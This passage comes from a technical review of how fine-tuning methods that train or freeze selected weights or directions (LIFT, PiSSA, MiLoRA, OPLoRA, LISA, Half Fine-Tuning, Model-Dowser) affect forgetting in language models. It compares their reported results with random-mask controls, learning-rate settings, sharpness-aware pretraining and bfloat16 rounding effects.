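Huang and colleagues also tested more directly which changes do the harm. They undid half of the changes and kept either the half largest in absolute terms or the half largest relative to the pretrained weight. When they kept the largest absolute changes, the general average was 57.7% after training on WinoGrande and 53.5% after WikiQA. When they kept the largest relative changes, it was 35.5% and 40.9%. Keeping the largest absolute changes preserves more total change by construction, yet the model forgot less. The largest relative changes are mostly to small weights, so changes to small weights seem to have done the harm, possibly because small weights tend to have larger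 gradients, as Zhou and colleagues found, which makes a change of a given size matter more.

The results with LoRA suggest the same. Huang and colleagues used the product of LoRA's two added matrices as the change to the weights, and undid only the 3% of changes with the lowest scores. The score is lowest where the change is large and the pretrained weight is close to zero.

| Model and new task | General tests, before undoing | General tests, after | New task, before | New task, after |
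|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, reading | 59.5% | 62.0% | 64.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama3-8B, medicine | 56.5% | 61.5% | 64.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2-7B, reading | 72.3% | 75.1% | 62.0% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2-7B, medicine | 70.6% | 75.0% | 58.9% | 58.9% |

The untuned models scored 62.0% and 75.6% on the general tests, so undoing a few changes, mostly to very small weights, reversed nearly all the forgetting while barely hurting performance on the new task. This seems to conflict with the idea that small weights are safe to train. But Huang and colleagues never undid a random set of changes for comparison, with either LoRA or full fine-tuning, so some of the recovery may be unrelated to size.

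## What happens when the large weights, or the dominant directions, are trained instead?

NanoAdam freezes a model's large weights to preserve what the model knows. Several other methods instead train the largest weights, or the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly, and one of them also reportedly causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. These approaches conflict partly because they define "large" differently, as some of these other methods measure size only after simplifying the matrix.

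### Size after low-rank approximation

In this matrix the largest weight is the 3:

| | from unit 1 | from unit 2 | from unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| to unit A | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| to unit B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| to unit C | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If units 1 and 2 both have an activation of 1 and unit 3 has 0, then units A and B both receive 4. The matrix multiplies this pattern of activations by 4. It multiplies a pattern in which only unit 3 is active by 3, and a pattern of 1, −1 and 0 by 1. These multipliers (4, 3 and 1) are the singular values, and the matrix is the sum of three simpler matrices, one for each. A low-rank approximation keeps only the strongest of them. Keeping just one gives:

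| | from unit 1 | from unit 2 | from unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| to unit A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| to unit B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| to unit C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest weight has vanished because it forms a pattern by itself, and the 1.5s have grown to 2 because they belong to a stronger one. A weight's size after approximation therefore reflects how much it contributes to the matrix's strongest patterns, not how much removing it would change the output. If the three activations are uncorrelated and equally strong, setting the 3 to zero still changes the output more than removing any other single weight.

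### LIFT: training the principal weights

*LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to choose which weights to train. For each weight matrix, its method, LIFT, computes a low-rank approximation and finds the positions of the largest entries, about 5% of the total. It then trains the original weights at those positions, called principal weights, and freezes the rest. It reselects the positions at intervals because training changes the approximation. Training only the principal weights cuts the optimiser's memory for LLaMA-2-7B from 27 GB to 1.3 GB.

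Most principal weights are not among the largest weights. If the same number of weights is chosen by raw size, the two sets share around 20% of their weights in the query and key matrices, but only about 5% in two of the feed-forward matrices. Two random masks that each cover 5% of a matrix would also overlap by 5%, so in those feed-forward matrices a principal weight is hardly more likely than any other to be one of the largest.

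LIFT learned new tasks slightly better than training all the weights. These are average accuracies on eight commonsense tests and seven arithmetic tests, each after training on similar questions:

| Task and model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, LLaMA-2-7B | 81.25% | 83.53% | 84.66% |
| Commonsense, LLaMA-3-8B | 83.46% | 86.64% | 87.88% |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 75.71% | 76.45% | 77.06% |
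| Arithmetic, LLaMA-2-7B | 72.93% | 72.79% | 73.74% |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-3-8B | 79.44% | 80.18% | 81.78% |

The comparison favours LIFT slightly because Liu and colleagues tried five mask sizes and report the one with the best test score, while full fine-tuning has no mask size to choose. For LLaMA-3-8B on commonsense, the two largest masks scored 84.16% and 83.67%, well below full fine-tuning. They also report gains of 2.02 and 1.52 points for two small Qwen2.5 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions. These gains amount to four and three more correct answers.

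The low-rank step seems to help. On arithmetic with LLaMA-2-7B, training the largest raw weights gave 72.64% and training those with the largest gradients gave 71.83%, compared with LIFT's 73.74%. On school maths problems, with three models and four seeds each, LIFT also beat masks chosen at random, by raw size, by gradient and by the movement score from pruning. But the 72.64% from training the largest raw weights almost exactly matched full fine-tuning, so training large weights doesn't always work as poorly as it did for Zhou and colleagues and for Choudhary and colleagues.

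### The noise test

To check that principal weights matter, Liu and colleagues added random noise with a spread of 0.01 to selected weights in LLaMA-2-7B. Adding noise to the principal weights raised perplexity sharply. As they added noise to more of these weights, the probability that the model answered "Spain" when asked which country Madrid is in fell to zero. Arithmetic accuracy did the same in a version fine-tuned on maths. Noise in weights chosen by other criteria had little effect.

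They don't name those criteria when describing the test, but raw magnitude was probably one of them. They do name it in a companion test on random matrices, where noise barely changed the largest singular value when weights were selected by magnitude or at random. If the main test also included magnitude, LLaMA-2-7B tolerates small changes to its largest weights quite well. That would fit the theory, in which sensitivity to a small change doesn't depend on a weight's size.

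The model may have collapsed partly because the disturbed weights act together, regardless of what each one stores. In the companion test, noise in the principal weights raised the largest singular value considerably even in random matrices, which contain no knowledge. A likely reason is that the largest entries of a low-rank approximation cluster in the same rows and columns. Suppose 100 weights each change by 0.01. If no two share a row or column, the change can't multiply any pattern of activations by more than 0.01. If all 100 are in one row, it can multiply a pattern by 0.1, although the norm of the change is the same. Disturbing randomly chosen weights that are equally clustered would test this explanation.

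### Training critical weights and forgetting less

Liu and colleagues also tested retention by fine-tuning models on maths and then measuring commonsense reasoning, which they treat as the old ability. With LLaMA-3.2-3B, LIFT scored over 5% better than full fine-tuning and 12% better than LoRA. With LLaMA-3-8B, it scored over 10% better than full fine-tuning and almost 20% better than LoRA, the source of their headline figure of up to 20% more retained knowledge.

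LIFT's reduced forgetting is puzzling because it trains the weights whose disturbance wrecks the model, and it produces larger weight changes than full fine-tuning does. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model forgets less because most of its weights stay unchanged. That may be right, but it would apply to any mask that trains the same number of weights, and they compared LIFT's retention only with that of LoRA and full fine-tuning.

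Random noise is also a poor substitute for training when testing which weights are safe to change. Maths problems are written in ordinary language, so a training step that damaged the model's basic language ability would raise the training loss, and later steps would tend to correct the damage. A weight can therefore be dangerous to disturb at random and still be fairly safe to train. This correction wouldn't protect knowledge that isn't needed to solve maths problems.

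The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. LoRA retained less than full fine-tuning in these tests, but *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) had reported the opposite. The 20% is measured against LoRA runs that may have been unusually aggressive. The figures are also differences between methods, not drops from the untuned model's score.

### Training or protecting the strongest directions

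Other methods choose whole directions instead of individual weights. Three variants of LoRA differ in which directions they allow training to change.

PiSSA trains the strongest ones. Meng, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *PiSSA*, split each matrix into a part with the largest singular values and a remainder. They freeze the remainder and write the strong part as the product of two trainable matrices:

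$$A = U_r S_r^{1/2}, \qquad B = S_r^{1/2} V_r^{\top}$$

Here $S_r$ contains the $r$ largest singular values, and $V_r$ and $U_r$ contain the corresponding input and output patterns. In the small matrix, with $r = 1$, PiSSA would train the block of 2s and freeze everything else. Meng and colleagues argue that LoRA starts slowly because the gradient for each of its two added matrices depends on the size of the other, and one starts at zero. PiSSA starts with two large matrices, so it learns faster. After training on maths, LLaMA-2-7B solved 53.07% of school maths problems with PiSSA, 42.30% with LoRA and 49.05% with full fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues measured only performance on the new tasks.

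*MiLoRA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite view, that the strong directions hold the important knowledge and the weak ones hold noise or rare information. It freezes the strong part and trains the part with the smallest singular values. However, the trained part only starts in the weak directions, and later training steps can still change the strong ones.

Xiong and Xie (2025), in *OPLoRA*, add that restriction. They train LoRA's two matrices as usual, but remove anything that would affect the $k$ strongest directions:

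$$\Delta W = (I - U_kU_k^{\top})\,BA\,(I - V_kV_k^{\top})$$

The right-hand bracket removes the $k$ strongest input patterns before the new matrices act, and the left-hand bracket removes the matching output patterns afterwards. Xiong and Xie prove that the update therefore leaves the $k$ largest singular values and their patterns exactly unchanged. This guarantee applies to the matrix, not the model's answers. Real activations mix strong and weak patterns, so the layer's output can still change for almost any input, and changes in earlier layers also alter the input it receives.

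### Which policy forgets less?

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on maths and measured forgetting by how poorly the tuned model's predictions on Wikipedia text matched the original's. The loss was 2.54 for MiLoRA, 3.24 for LoRA and 6.07 for PiSSA. (An unchanged model wouldn't score zero, because the measure includes the original model's uncertainty.) On this evidence, a model forgets less if fine-tuning protects the strong directions instead of training them.

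But learning rates make the result hard to interpret. Meng and colleagues used a small learning rate and large batches. When Wang and colleagues copied those settings, PiSSA averaged 29.4% on two maths tests, ahead of LoRA (23.6%) and MiLoRA (22.6%). When Wang and colleagues used their own settings, the order reversed, with MiLoRA at 35.1%, LoRA at 33.7% and PiSSA at 30.8%. PiSSA starts from large matrices, so the same step changes their product more, and a learning rate that suits LoRA may be too high for PiSSA. Wang and colleagues measured forgetting only under the settings that suit MiLoRA.

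They also tried starting from randomly chosen directions, which gave 63.2% on school maths problems, compared with 64.0% for the weakest directions and 60.7% for the strongest. Choosing the weakest directions instead of random ones added less than a point, so most of the gain came from avoiding the strongest.

Xiong and Xie tested all three variants on two models with about seven billion parameters each, which they trained on commonsense questions, maths or code. These are averages over three tests outside the training subject, with OPLoRA protecting 128 directions:

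| Model and training data | LoRA | PiSSA | MiLoRA | OPLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, commonsense | 30.8% | 15.1% | 29.4% | 31.3% |
| LLaMA-2, maths | 49.6% | 46.8% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-2, code | 56.1% | 55.6% | 56.2% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5, commonsense | 49.5% | 24.3% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5, maths | 61.0% | 51.8% | 60.3% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5, code | 60.3% | 57.6% | 60.0% | 60.7% |

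OPLoRA scores highest in every row, but it beats plain LoRA by less than one point in five of the six. Without scores for the untuned models, we can't tell how much knowledge the models lost with LoRA. When OPLoRA protected only 16 directions, its three scores for LLaMA-2 after commonsense training were identical to LoRA's, which looks like a copying error.

PiSSA comes last in every row, though some of its runs failed. After commonsense training with PiSSA, LLaMA-2 scored close to chance on several of the tests it had trained for. Xiong and Xie gave every method the same learning rate, 10 to 15 times higher than Meng and colleagues used. When LLaMA-2 trained on maths or code, PiSSA learned the new task better than LoRA and scored only 2.9 points (maths) and 0.6 points (code) lower on the other tests.

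MiLoRA's result for Qwen2.5 also casts doubt on the idea that strong directions hold the knowledge. After commonsense training with MiLoRA, the model solved 2.6% of coding problems, compared with 58.6% after ordinary LoRA, which does not protect the strong directions.

Training principal weights doesn't necessarily change the strongest direction. In the small matrix, the 2.5s and 1.5s are all principal weights. Changing the 2.5s to 3 and the 1.5s to 1 raises the multiplier of 1 to 2 but leaves the multiplier of 4 and its pattern unchanged. Training only the smallest weights can still change the strongest direction. Changing the zeros that connect unit 3 to units A and B to 0.5 raises the multiplier of 4 to about 4.13 and brings unit 3 into its pattern.

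Liu and colleagues found that LIFT rotated the dominant directions in several matrices of LLaMA-3.2-3B much further than LoRA or full fine-tuning did. LLaMA-3.2-3B is also one of the models in which LIFT retained more knowledge than either method. If those measurements are right, changing the dominant directions needn't cause forgetting.

### Reinforcement learning changes different weights

All the training so far in this section was supervised, meaning the model learned to imitate given answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the ones that pass more likely. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined which weights this kind of training changes.

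One study, using LIFT's definition of principal weights, found that reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than chance would predict. It changed the weights with the smallest raw magnitudes more often than chance, partly because rounding hides small changes to large weights. The few principal weights that did change mostly had small raw magnitudes.

Zhu and colleagues say that supervised training, by contrast, targets principal weights. Their evidence is stronger for directions than for individual weights. In two Qwen3 models, supervised training rotated the strongest directions and altered the singular values far more than reinforcement learning did. For the larger model, they compared versions with similar maths performance. But the supervised runs they examined changed 81 to 99% of all weights, so individual principal weights couldn't have changed much more often than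 chance.

They then restricted reinforcement learning to particular groups of weights in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. These are average scores on four maths tests:

| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal half | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Other half | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
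| Small or not principal | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training the principal half gave results about 1.5 points worse than training the other half. Training the small weights beat training a random set that was a quarter larger, by 1.4 and 0.9 points. This supports the idea that small weights are good for learning, and unlike most of the evidence for that idea, it comes from an experiment that includes a random mask. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether the model kept its other abilities.

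PiSSA also showed no clear gain over LoRA here across several ranks and learning rates, and its training often collapsed early at the higher learning rates.

### LISA: always training the layers with the largest norms

In *LISA*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the size of whole layers, recording each layer's average norm while training models with LoRA. The embedding layer or the output layer, which turns vectors back into words, often had a norm hundreds of times larger than the layers between them. With full fine-tuning, the difference was much smaller.

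They took this to mean that LoRA puts more emphasis on the first and last layers, and designed LISA to imitate it. LISA always trains these two layers, along with a few middle layers that it picks at random and re-picks at regular intervals. With two of 32 middle layers active, each has a one-in-sixteen chance of being trained in any interval. LISA therefore uses the norms only to choose which layers are always trained.

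It isn't clear that these norms reflect pretrained knowledge. Fine-tuning rarely changes a pretrained layer's norm by much, so the norms should look similar under both methods. The large difference suggests that, for the middle layers, Pan and colleagues measured LoRA's small added matrices.

After LISA training on 52,000 conversations generated by GPT-4, LLaMA-2-7B scored 4.94 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with 4.75 for full fine-tuning and 4.45 for LoRA. With other random choices of middle layers, LISA training gave scores of 4.92 and 4.89, so the choice hardly mattered.

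Full fine-tuning caused almost no forgetting on general tests, so LISA's scores on them don't show that it prevents forgetting. Across three models and three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the largest drop was 0.39 points. LLaMA-2-7B's MMLU score went from 45.87% to 45.66% with full fine-tuning and to 46.21% with LISA.

### Why the results conflict with claim B

LIFT and NanoAdam measure size so differently that they aren't true opposites. In the feed-forward matrices, LIFT picks the largest raw weights about as often as a random mask would. Its retention results therefore don't show that training large weights is safe. However, they count against the stronger version of claim B, that a model keeps its knowledge only if its large weights stay frozen, because LIFT gives those weights no particular protection.

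The type of training explains some of the disagreement about learning. Principal weights did best in supervised training and worst in reinforcement learning, so a mask that works well for one may work badly for the other. The type of training doesn't explain the disagreement about forgetting, because the retention results for NanoAdam, LIFT, MiLoRA and OPLoRA all come from supervised training.

Researchers also measure retention differently, and can read the same change in opposite ways. Zhu and colleagues tracked how far the model's predictions moved from the original model's. The predictions moved most slowly when only principal weights were trainable, and they took this as a sign of blocked learning. Wang and colleagues treat closeness to the original predictions as a sign of less forgetting. They measured it on Wikipedia text, not during maths training as Zhu and colleagues did, so the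 two results needn't conflict. But we can't tell from slow movement alone whether a model is protecting its knowledge or failing to learn.

Weak baselines probably matter most. PiSSA's worst results came at learning rates far above the one its designers chose, and LIFT's largest advantage was over a LoRA run that forgot more than full fine-tuning did. Liu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues compared how well models learned with their selections and with random ones, but none trained a random selection of the same size and then tested the model's old abilities.

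## Does it matter which weights are frozen, or only how much is changed?

NanoAdam, GaLLoP and LIFT use different rules to choose which weights to train, and their designers all report less forgetting than with ordinary fine-tuning. In those tests, each method trained about 5% of the weights or fewer at any one time, and that alone might explain the benefit. None of the three teams measured forgetting after training the same number of randomly chosen weights, but researchers working on two other methods did measure forgetting with randomly chosen weights.

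### Why any mask might help

Suppose, as in the theory section, that a unit has 1,000 incoming weights and every activation is 1 or −1. Fine-tuning changes each weight by 0.01, with signs chosen so that the changes add up for a new input and shift the unit's sum by 10. An old input has the same sign as the new one at 600 connections and the opposite sign at 400, so its sum shifts by (600 − 400) × 0.01 = 2. If a random mask leaves only 100 weights trainable, the signs match at about 60 of them and differ at about 40, so the old input's sum shifts by about 0.2. If the loss on the old input increases by half the squared shift, the mask reduces that increase from 2 to about 0.02.

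However, the sum for the new input shifts by only 1. If the new task needs a shift of 10, the 100 trainable weights have to change by 0.1 each, and the old sum shifts by 2 again. So the mask protects this unit only if ordinary training would have changed its sum more than the new task required. That can easily happen, because fine-tuning usually runs for a fixed number of passes through the data. But in that case, a lower learning rate or a shorter run might protect the old abilities just as well without a mask.

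### Freezing half of a model at random

Half Fine-Tuning (Hui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *HFT*) freezes half of a language model without scoring the weights. In each layer it trains two of the four attention matrices, chosen at random, and one or two of the three feed-forward matrices. It always trains the embedding and output layers. The theoretical argument for the method treats freezing as a penalty on moving the frozen weights, and it would apply equally to any other half.

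Hui and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on a large mix of instructions and answers. They measured general abilities with six tests, including reasoning, coding and maths, and recall of facts with three sets of questions:

| | General abilities | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34.4% | 22.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 41.0% | 14.7% |
| Full fine-tuning, half the learning rate | 40.4% | 13.7% |
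| Half Fine-Tuning | 42.9% | 18.1% |
| LoRA | 38.0% | 22.2% |

Half Fine-Tuning prevented about two fifths of the loss in recall and improved general abilities more than full fine-tuning did. Recall stayed between 17.8% and 18.3% across five random choices of which half to train, so the result depended little on the choice.

Halving the learning rate didn't help, which counts against the idea that Half Fine-Tuning is just a gentler way to train. But this was the only other rate tested, and a much lower one might have retained more. LoRA kept nearly all the recall but learned less.

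The benefit also appeared in newer models. After training on a different set of instructions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 59.4% of trivia questions correctly with Half Fine-Tuning and 52.7% with full fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 57.3% and 55.0%.

If only the amount of freezing mattered, any half would do. Hui and colleagues tested this by training LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on eight tasks in turn, with a new choice of trainable weights for each task:

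| Weights trained | Average score after all eight tasks | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45.7% | −10.2 points |
| Half the matrices, from anywhere in the model | 46.9% | −9.2 points |
| Every other layer | 47.9% | −8.3 points |
| Half the matrices within each layer | 51.3% | −5.6 points |

All three ways of freezing half the model helped, but spreading the frozen matrices evenly helped most. A separate experiment with Llama-3.1-8B always froze the query and key matrices instead of choosing the attention matrices at random. The resulting model scored 57.9% on trivia, still well above full fine-tuning, but 40.1% on MMLU, compared with 58.2% for ordinary Half Fine-Tuning. So two masks that freeze similar amounts can differ greatly in what they preserve, though none of these masks was based on weight size.

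Recall also doesn't fall as clearly as Hui and colleagues describe when the share of trainable weights rises. The detailed scores for LLaMA-2-7B average 14.8% with 38.9% of the weights trainable, 18.1% with half and 18.0% with 61.1%. The amount of freezing alone can't explain why a model with more weights frozen recalled less than models with fewer frozen.

### Random masks against an importance score

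Half Fine-Tuning freezes whole matrices, whereas claim B is about individual weights. Hwang and colleagues provide a closer comparison. They tested Model-Dowser, which scores weights by size, activation and output sensitivity, against random masks that left the same share of weights trainable. Xu and Zhang had already used random masks to choose which individual weights to train in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024).

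These are the average scores on six old tests after training on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, cartoons and sketches, with masks across every layer of the language model. The random results are averages over three masks:

| Share of weights trained | NVILA, random | NVILA, Model-Dowser | LLaVA, random | LLaVA, Model-Dowser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.5% | 56.6% | 54.6% | 55.8% |
| 25% | 49.0% | 53.0% | 43.3% | 48.2% |
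| 50% | 39.2% | 47.5% | 20.4% | 27.9% |
| 75% | 25.6% | 35.5% | 12.0% | 13.6% |
| 90% | 20.4% | 24.9% | 9.8% | 10.2% |

Before training, NVILA scored 62.3% and LLaVA 61.0%. Full fine-tuning left them at 13.8% and 9.4%. (One of the paper's tables gives these last two figures the other way round, but a second table and the results for 90% both fit this order.)

At 10%, nearly all the protection came from how many weights were frozen rather than which ones. A random mask kept NVILA 40.7 points above full fine-tuning, and choosing the weights by score added only 2.1 more. For LLaVA, the random mask gave a 45.2-point advantage and using the score added 1.2. New-task accuracy hardly differed between the two masks, at 90.7% and 90.5% for NVILA.

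The choice of weights mattered more when half of them were trainable. Model-Dowser then kept 8.3 points more than random masks in NVILA and 7.5 more in LLaVA, again with almost the same accuracy on the new task. That was about a quarter of its total advantage over full fine-tuning in NVILA and two fifths in LLaVA. These results are good evidence that some weights are safer to train than others, and that a score calculated before training can partly identify them.

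With random masks, the damage to NVILA was almost proportional to the share of weights trained. Training 25% of them caused 27% of the damage that full fine-tuning caused, training 50% caused 48%, and training 75% caused 76%. But for LLaVA, training only half the weights caused 79% of the damage from full fine-tuning.

The results for captioning photographs were similar. With 10% of the weights trainable, NVILA averaged 62.3% on the old tests with random masks and 62.7% with Model-Dowser. With 50% trainable, the averages were 44.8% and 55.2%. The 62.3% average was the same as before fine-tuning, but only because a gain on one test in Chinese offset losses on the others.

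The caption scores suggest that full fine-tuning was too aggressive. NVILA scored 134.8 on a measure of agreement with human-written captions when a random 10% of its weights were trainable, but only 98.2 when all of them were. A better-tuned full run might have learned more and forgotten less, so the settings may explain part of the random masks' large advantage.

Claim B's advocates train less than 10% of the weights. If the gap between a random mask and a good one keeps shrinking below 10%, the choice of weights explains very little of their results. This is an extrapolation, because Hwang and colleagues did not test shares below 10% or masks based on size alone.

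Forgetting can also be lower under other selection rules. *Overcoming Generic Knowledge Loss with Selective Parameter Update* (2024), for example, uses gradients to choose which weights to train. When rules that pick very different weights all seem to work, the reason may be that they all limit how many weights change.

### How far the weights move, and in which direction

The theory section approximated the effect of a change in the weights using the slope and curvature of the loss. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, apply the same approximation to the loss on pretraining data. After long pretraining the slope is small, so if fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta$,

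$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

where $\|\Delta\|$ is the total distance moved and $\kappa$ is the curvature along the direction of the change. Neither factor refers to the size of the weights. A mask can reduce forgetting by shortening the distance or by steering the change into flatter directions. If it halves the squared distance but triples the curvature, forgetting rises by half.

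Hui and colleagues' measurements suggest that freezing shortens the distance. After eight rounds of training, the matrices their method had selected every time had moved about as far as in full fine-tuning, and the others had moved roughly in proportion to how often they had been selected. Freezing some weights didn't make the trainable ones move further. If every weight moves equally far, freezing a random half halves $\|\Delta\|^2$, and freezing 90% cuts it to a tenth.

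The learning-rate result is harder to explain this way. Halving the rate should roughly halve each weight's movement and so cut $\|\Delta\|^2$ to about a quarter. That is a smaller change than freezing half the weights would leave, yet the model with the halved rate recalled fewer facts. Either the direction of the change matters a great deal, or the recall tests partly measure something other than lost knowledge.

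To test the role of curvature, Watts and colleagues compared AdamW with Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM) for pretraining small language models of 20 to 150 million parameters. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way uphill, measures the slope there, and uses that slope to update the original weights. This favours flat regions of the loss but roughly doubles the computation.

They then fine-tuned two 60-million-parameter models on computer code, one pretrained with AdamW and the other with SAM. At the same loss on code, the pretraining loss had risen by about 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model. Raising the peak learning rate during pretraining, or shortening the final phase in which the learning rate falls, also reduced forgetting, even when it made the pretrained model slightly worse.

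The approximation was rough. It usually overestimated the damage and became less accurate at high fine-tuning learning rates and after very long pretraining. But the models pretrained with SAM consistently had lower curvature along the direction of fine-tuning, and Watts and colleagues attribute the improvement to this flatness rather than to the weights moving a shorter distance.

The effect also appeared in a larger model, OLMo-2-1B, which received a final 50 billion tokens of pretraining with either SAM or the standard recipe. After fine-tuning on maths problems to the same loss, the SAM version lost 31% less of its average score on general tests than the standard version. It lost 35% less after training on instructions, and 40% less when its weights were rounded to four bits. For a collection of music-related text, the paper's conclusion reports no improvement, although an earlier passage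 lists it as a success.

Differences in pretraining can make two models forget very different amounts while learning the same task equally well. A mask that works on one model may therefore be unnecessary on another, and comparisons between masks are fair only if every run starts from the same pretrained weights.

### When rounding does the freezing

Large weights can also stay fixed by accident. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only about two or three significant digits. The gaps between the values it can store grow with the size of the number, and a change smaller than about half a gap disappears in rounding. From the rule that Zhu and colleagues give for this threshold, one can work out the smallest change that registers:

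| Size of weight | Gap to the next value | Smallest change that registers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0039 | about 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 0.00024 | about 0.00012 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | about 0.000004 |

A step of 0.00001 therefore changes the weight of 0.001 but has no effect on the other two. Hui and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues both used a learning rate of 0.00002, and an AdamW step is usually about as large as the learning rate. If the only copy of the weights is in bfloat16, steps of that size never change a weight above about 0.008, no matter how many there are. Full fine-tuning would then resemble the training that claim B recommends, with the small weights changing and the large ones fixed.

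Keeping a second copy of the weights in 32 bits avoids this. Seven steps of 0.00002 in the same direction add up to 0.00014 in that copy, which is enough to change a weight of 0.05 when the software rounds it again.

Rounding could distort a test of claim B in two ways. A model might learn almost nothing when only its largest weights are trained, which would make those weights look unsuited to new tasks. Full fine-tuning might also cause less forgetting than it would at higher precision, because many weights never change. Whether either happens depends on the experiment's settings, and Hwang and colleagues, for example, don't state the precision of their stored weights. These effects aren't universal, since the supervised runs that Zhu and colleagues examined had changed at least 81% of the weights.

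Zhu and colleagues also caution that rounding alone doesn't explain why weights stay unchanged. In reinforcement learning, their software kept the optimiser's values in 32 bits, yet many stored weights still didn't change. Most of those weights did change when they raised the learning rate. They conclude that training had been making only small updates to some weights, and that rounding hid those updates.

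### Changed outputs and lost knowledge

How far the weights move is an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed, because some movements barely affect its predictions. For a small training step, Zhu and colleagues prove that if the predictions shift by no more than $K$, the weights move by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

Here $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\mu$ is the lowest Fisher information in any direction that the step can take. With $K$ at 0.01, the limit on the distance is 0.2 if $\mu$ is 0.5, but 2 if $\mu$ is 0.005. The same shift in predictions therefore allows ten times as much movement in a network with insensitive directions.

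This makes the shift in outputs an attractive alternative measure. Zhu and colleagues cite *RL's Razor* (2025) for the argument that reinforcement learning ends with a model whose predictions are still close to the original's. But the choice of inputs matters, because on the new task the shift includes the change that training was meant to produce. In the example of the unit with 1,000 weights, the sum for the new input shifted five times as far as the sum for the old one.

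Even a large drop in scores on old tasks doesn't prove that the model has lost knowledge. In Hui and colleagues' eight-task experiment, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat was fully fine-tuned on one task after another. After the first four tasks, it scored 48.3% on the first and 46.4% on the second, both classification tasks. After the fifth, a set of science questions, those scores fell to 6.7% and 0.4%. After the sixth, a set of arithmetic problems, they rose to 47.4% and 43.1%.

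Arithmetic problems can't have retaught the model to classify text. A score of 0.4% is also far below what guessing would give, so the model was probably answering in the wrong form. Most of the lost performance was evidently recoverable, although Hui and colleagues call the fifth-round collapse severe catastrophic forgetting. Half Fine-Tuning largely avoided the collapse, scoring 47.8% and 46.0% at the same stage, so some of its benefit may come from keeping the form of the model's answers stable. It also kept an advantage on the second task to the end, scoring 66.3% compared with 44.0%.

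LoRA produced a more extreme case. It looks like the worst method for retention on the science questions but better than full fine-tuning on MMLU. After all eight tasks, the model answered none of the science questions correctly, although it had scored 41.3% on them one task earlier. Its MMLU score was still 43.3%, compared with 35.5% for the fully fine-tuned model. Hui and colleagues say they score MMLU by the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, which would make the score depend less on how the model writes its answers.

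The recall tests have a similar weakness. They give the model no worked examples and count an answer only if it exactly matches the reference. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-2-13B scored 24.0% on the trivia questions, while the smaller 7B model scored 40.2%. The larger model is unlikely to have known so much less, so it's hard to tell how much of the loss in recall, or of Half Fine-Tuning's advantage, involves knowledge.

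Hui and colleagues took LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had fine-tuned for conversation, and reset a random half of its matrices to their pretrained values. Recall rose from 5.7% to 13.7%, compared with 22.9% in the pretrained model. The score for general abilities fell from 37.6% to 36.2%, losing 1.4 of the 3.2 points that fine-tuning had added. Undoing a random half of the changes therefore recovered nearly half the lost recall and erased nearly half the gain in general abilities. Huang and colleagues did not compare their selective resets with a random control like this one.

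### What a fair test of claim B would need

A fair test would start from one pretrained model and compare at least these training runs:

| Weights trained | What the run would help to establish |
|---|---|
| All, at several learning rates and lengths | Whether gentler ordinary training does as well |
| A random set, with several different draws | How much protection comes from freezing that many weights |
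| The smallest | Whether claim B's own rule does better than chance |
| The largest | Whether training large weights does more harm, as claim B implies |
| Those with the lowest sensitivity times activation | Whether size adds anything to a direct estimate of the harm |

Every mask in the test would have to train the same number of weights in each matrix and treat the embedding, normalisation and output layers the same way. Otherwise, a difference between layers could be mistaken for an effect of weight size. The test should also cover several update ratios, because in Hwang and colleagues' experiments the choice of weights made little difference at 10% but a substantial difference at 50%. For an image model with a new output layer, the test should include a run that trains only that layer.

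Each mask also needs its own learning rate, because a rate that suits 1% of the weights may be far too high for all of them. The comparison can follow Watts and colleagues, who fine-tuned each model at many learning rates, plotted the loss on the new data against the loss on the old, and compared the best trade-offs. This prevents a method from looking good simply because it learned less. The runs should keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, so that rounding doesn't freeze the large ones in every run.

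Retention should be measured in several ways. Loss on text like the pretraining data and tests scored from the model's probabilities don't depend on the model following an answer format. Retesting after brief training on the old format would help separate lost knowledge from a changed style of answering. Recording how far the weights and predictions moved would show whether a mask worked by limiting the change or by directing it where it did no harm.

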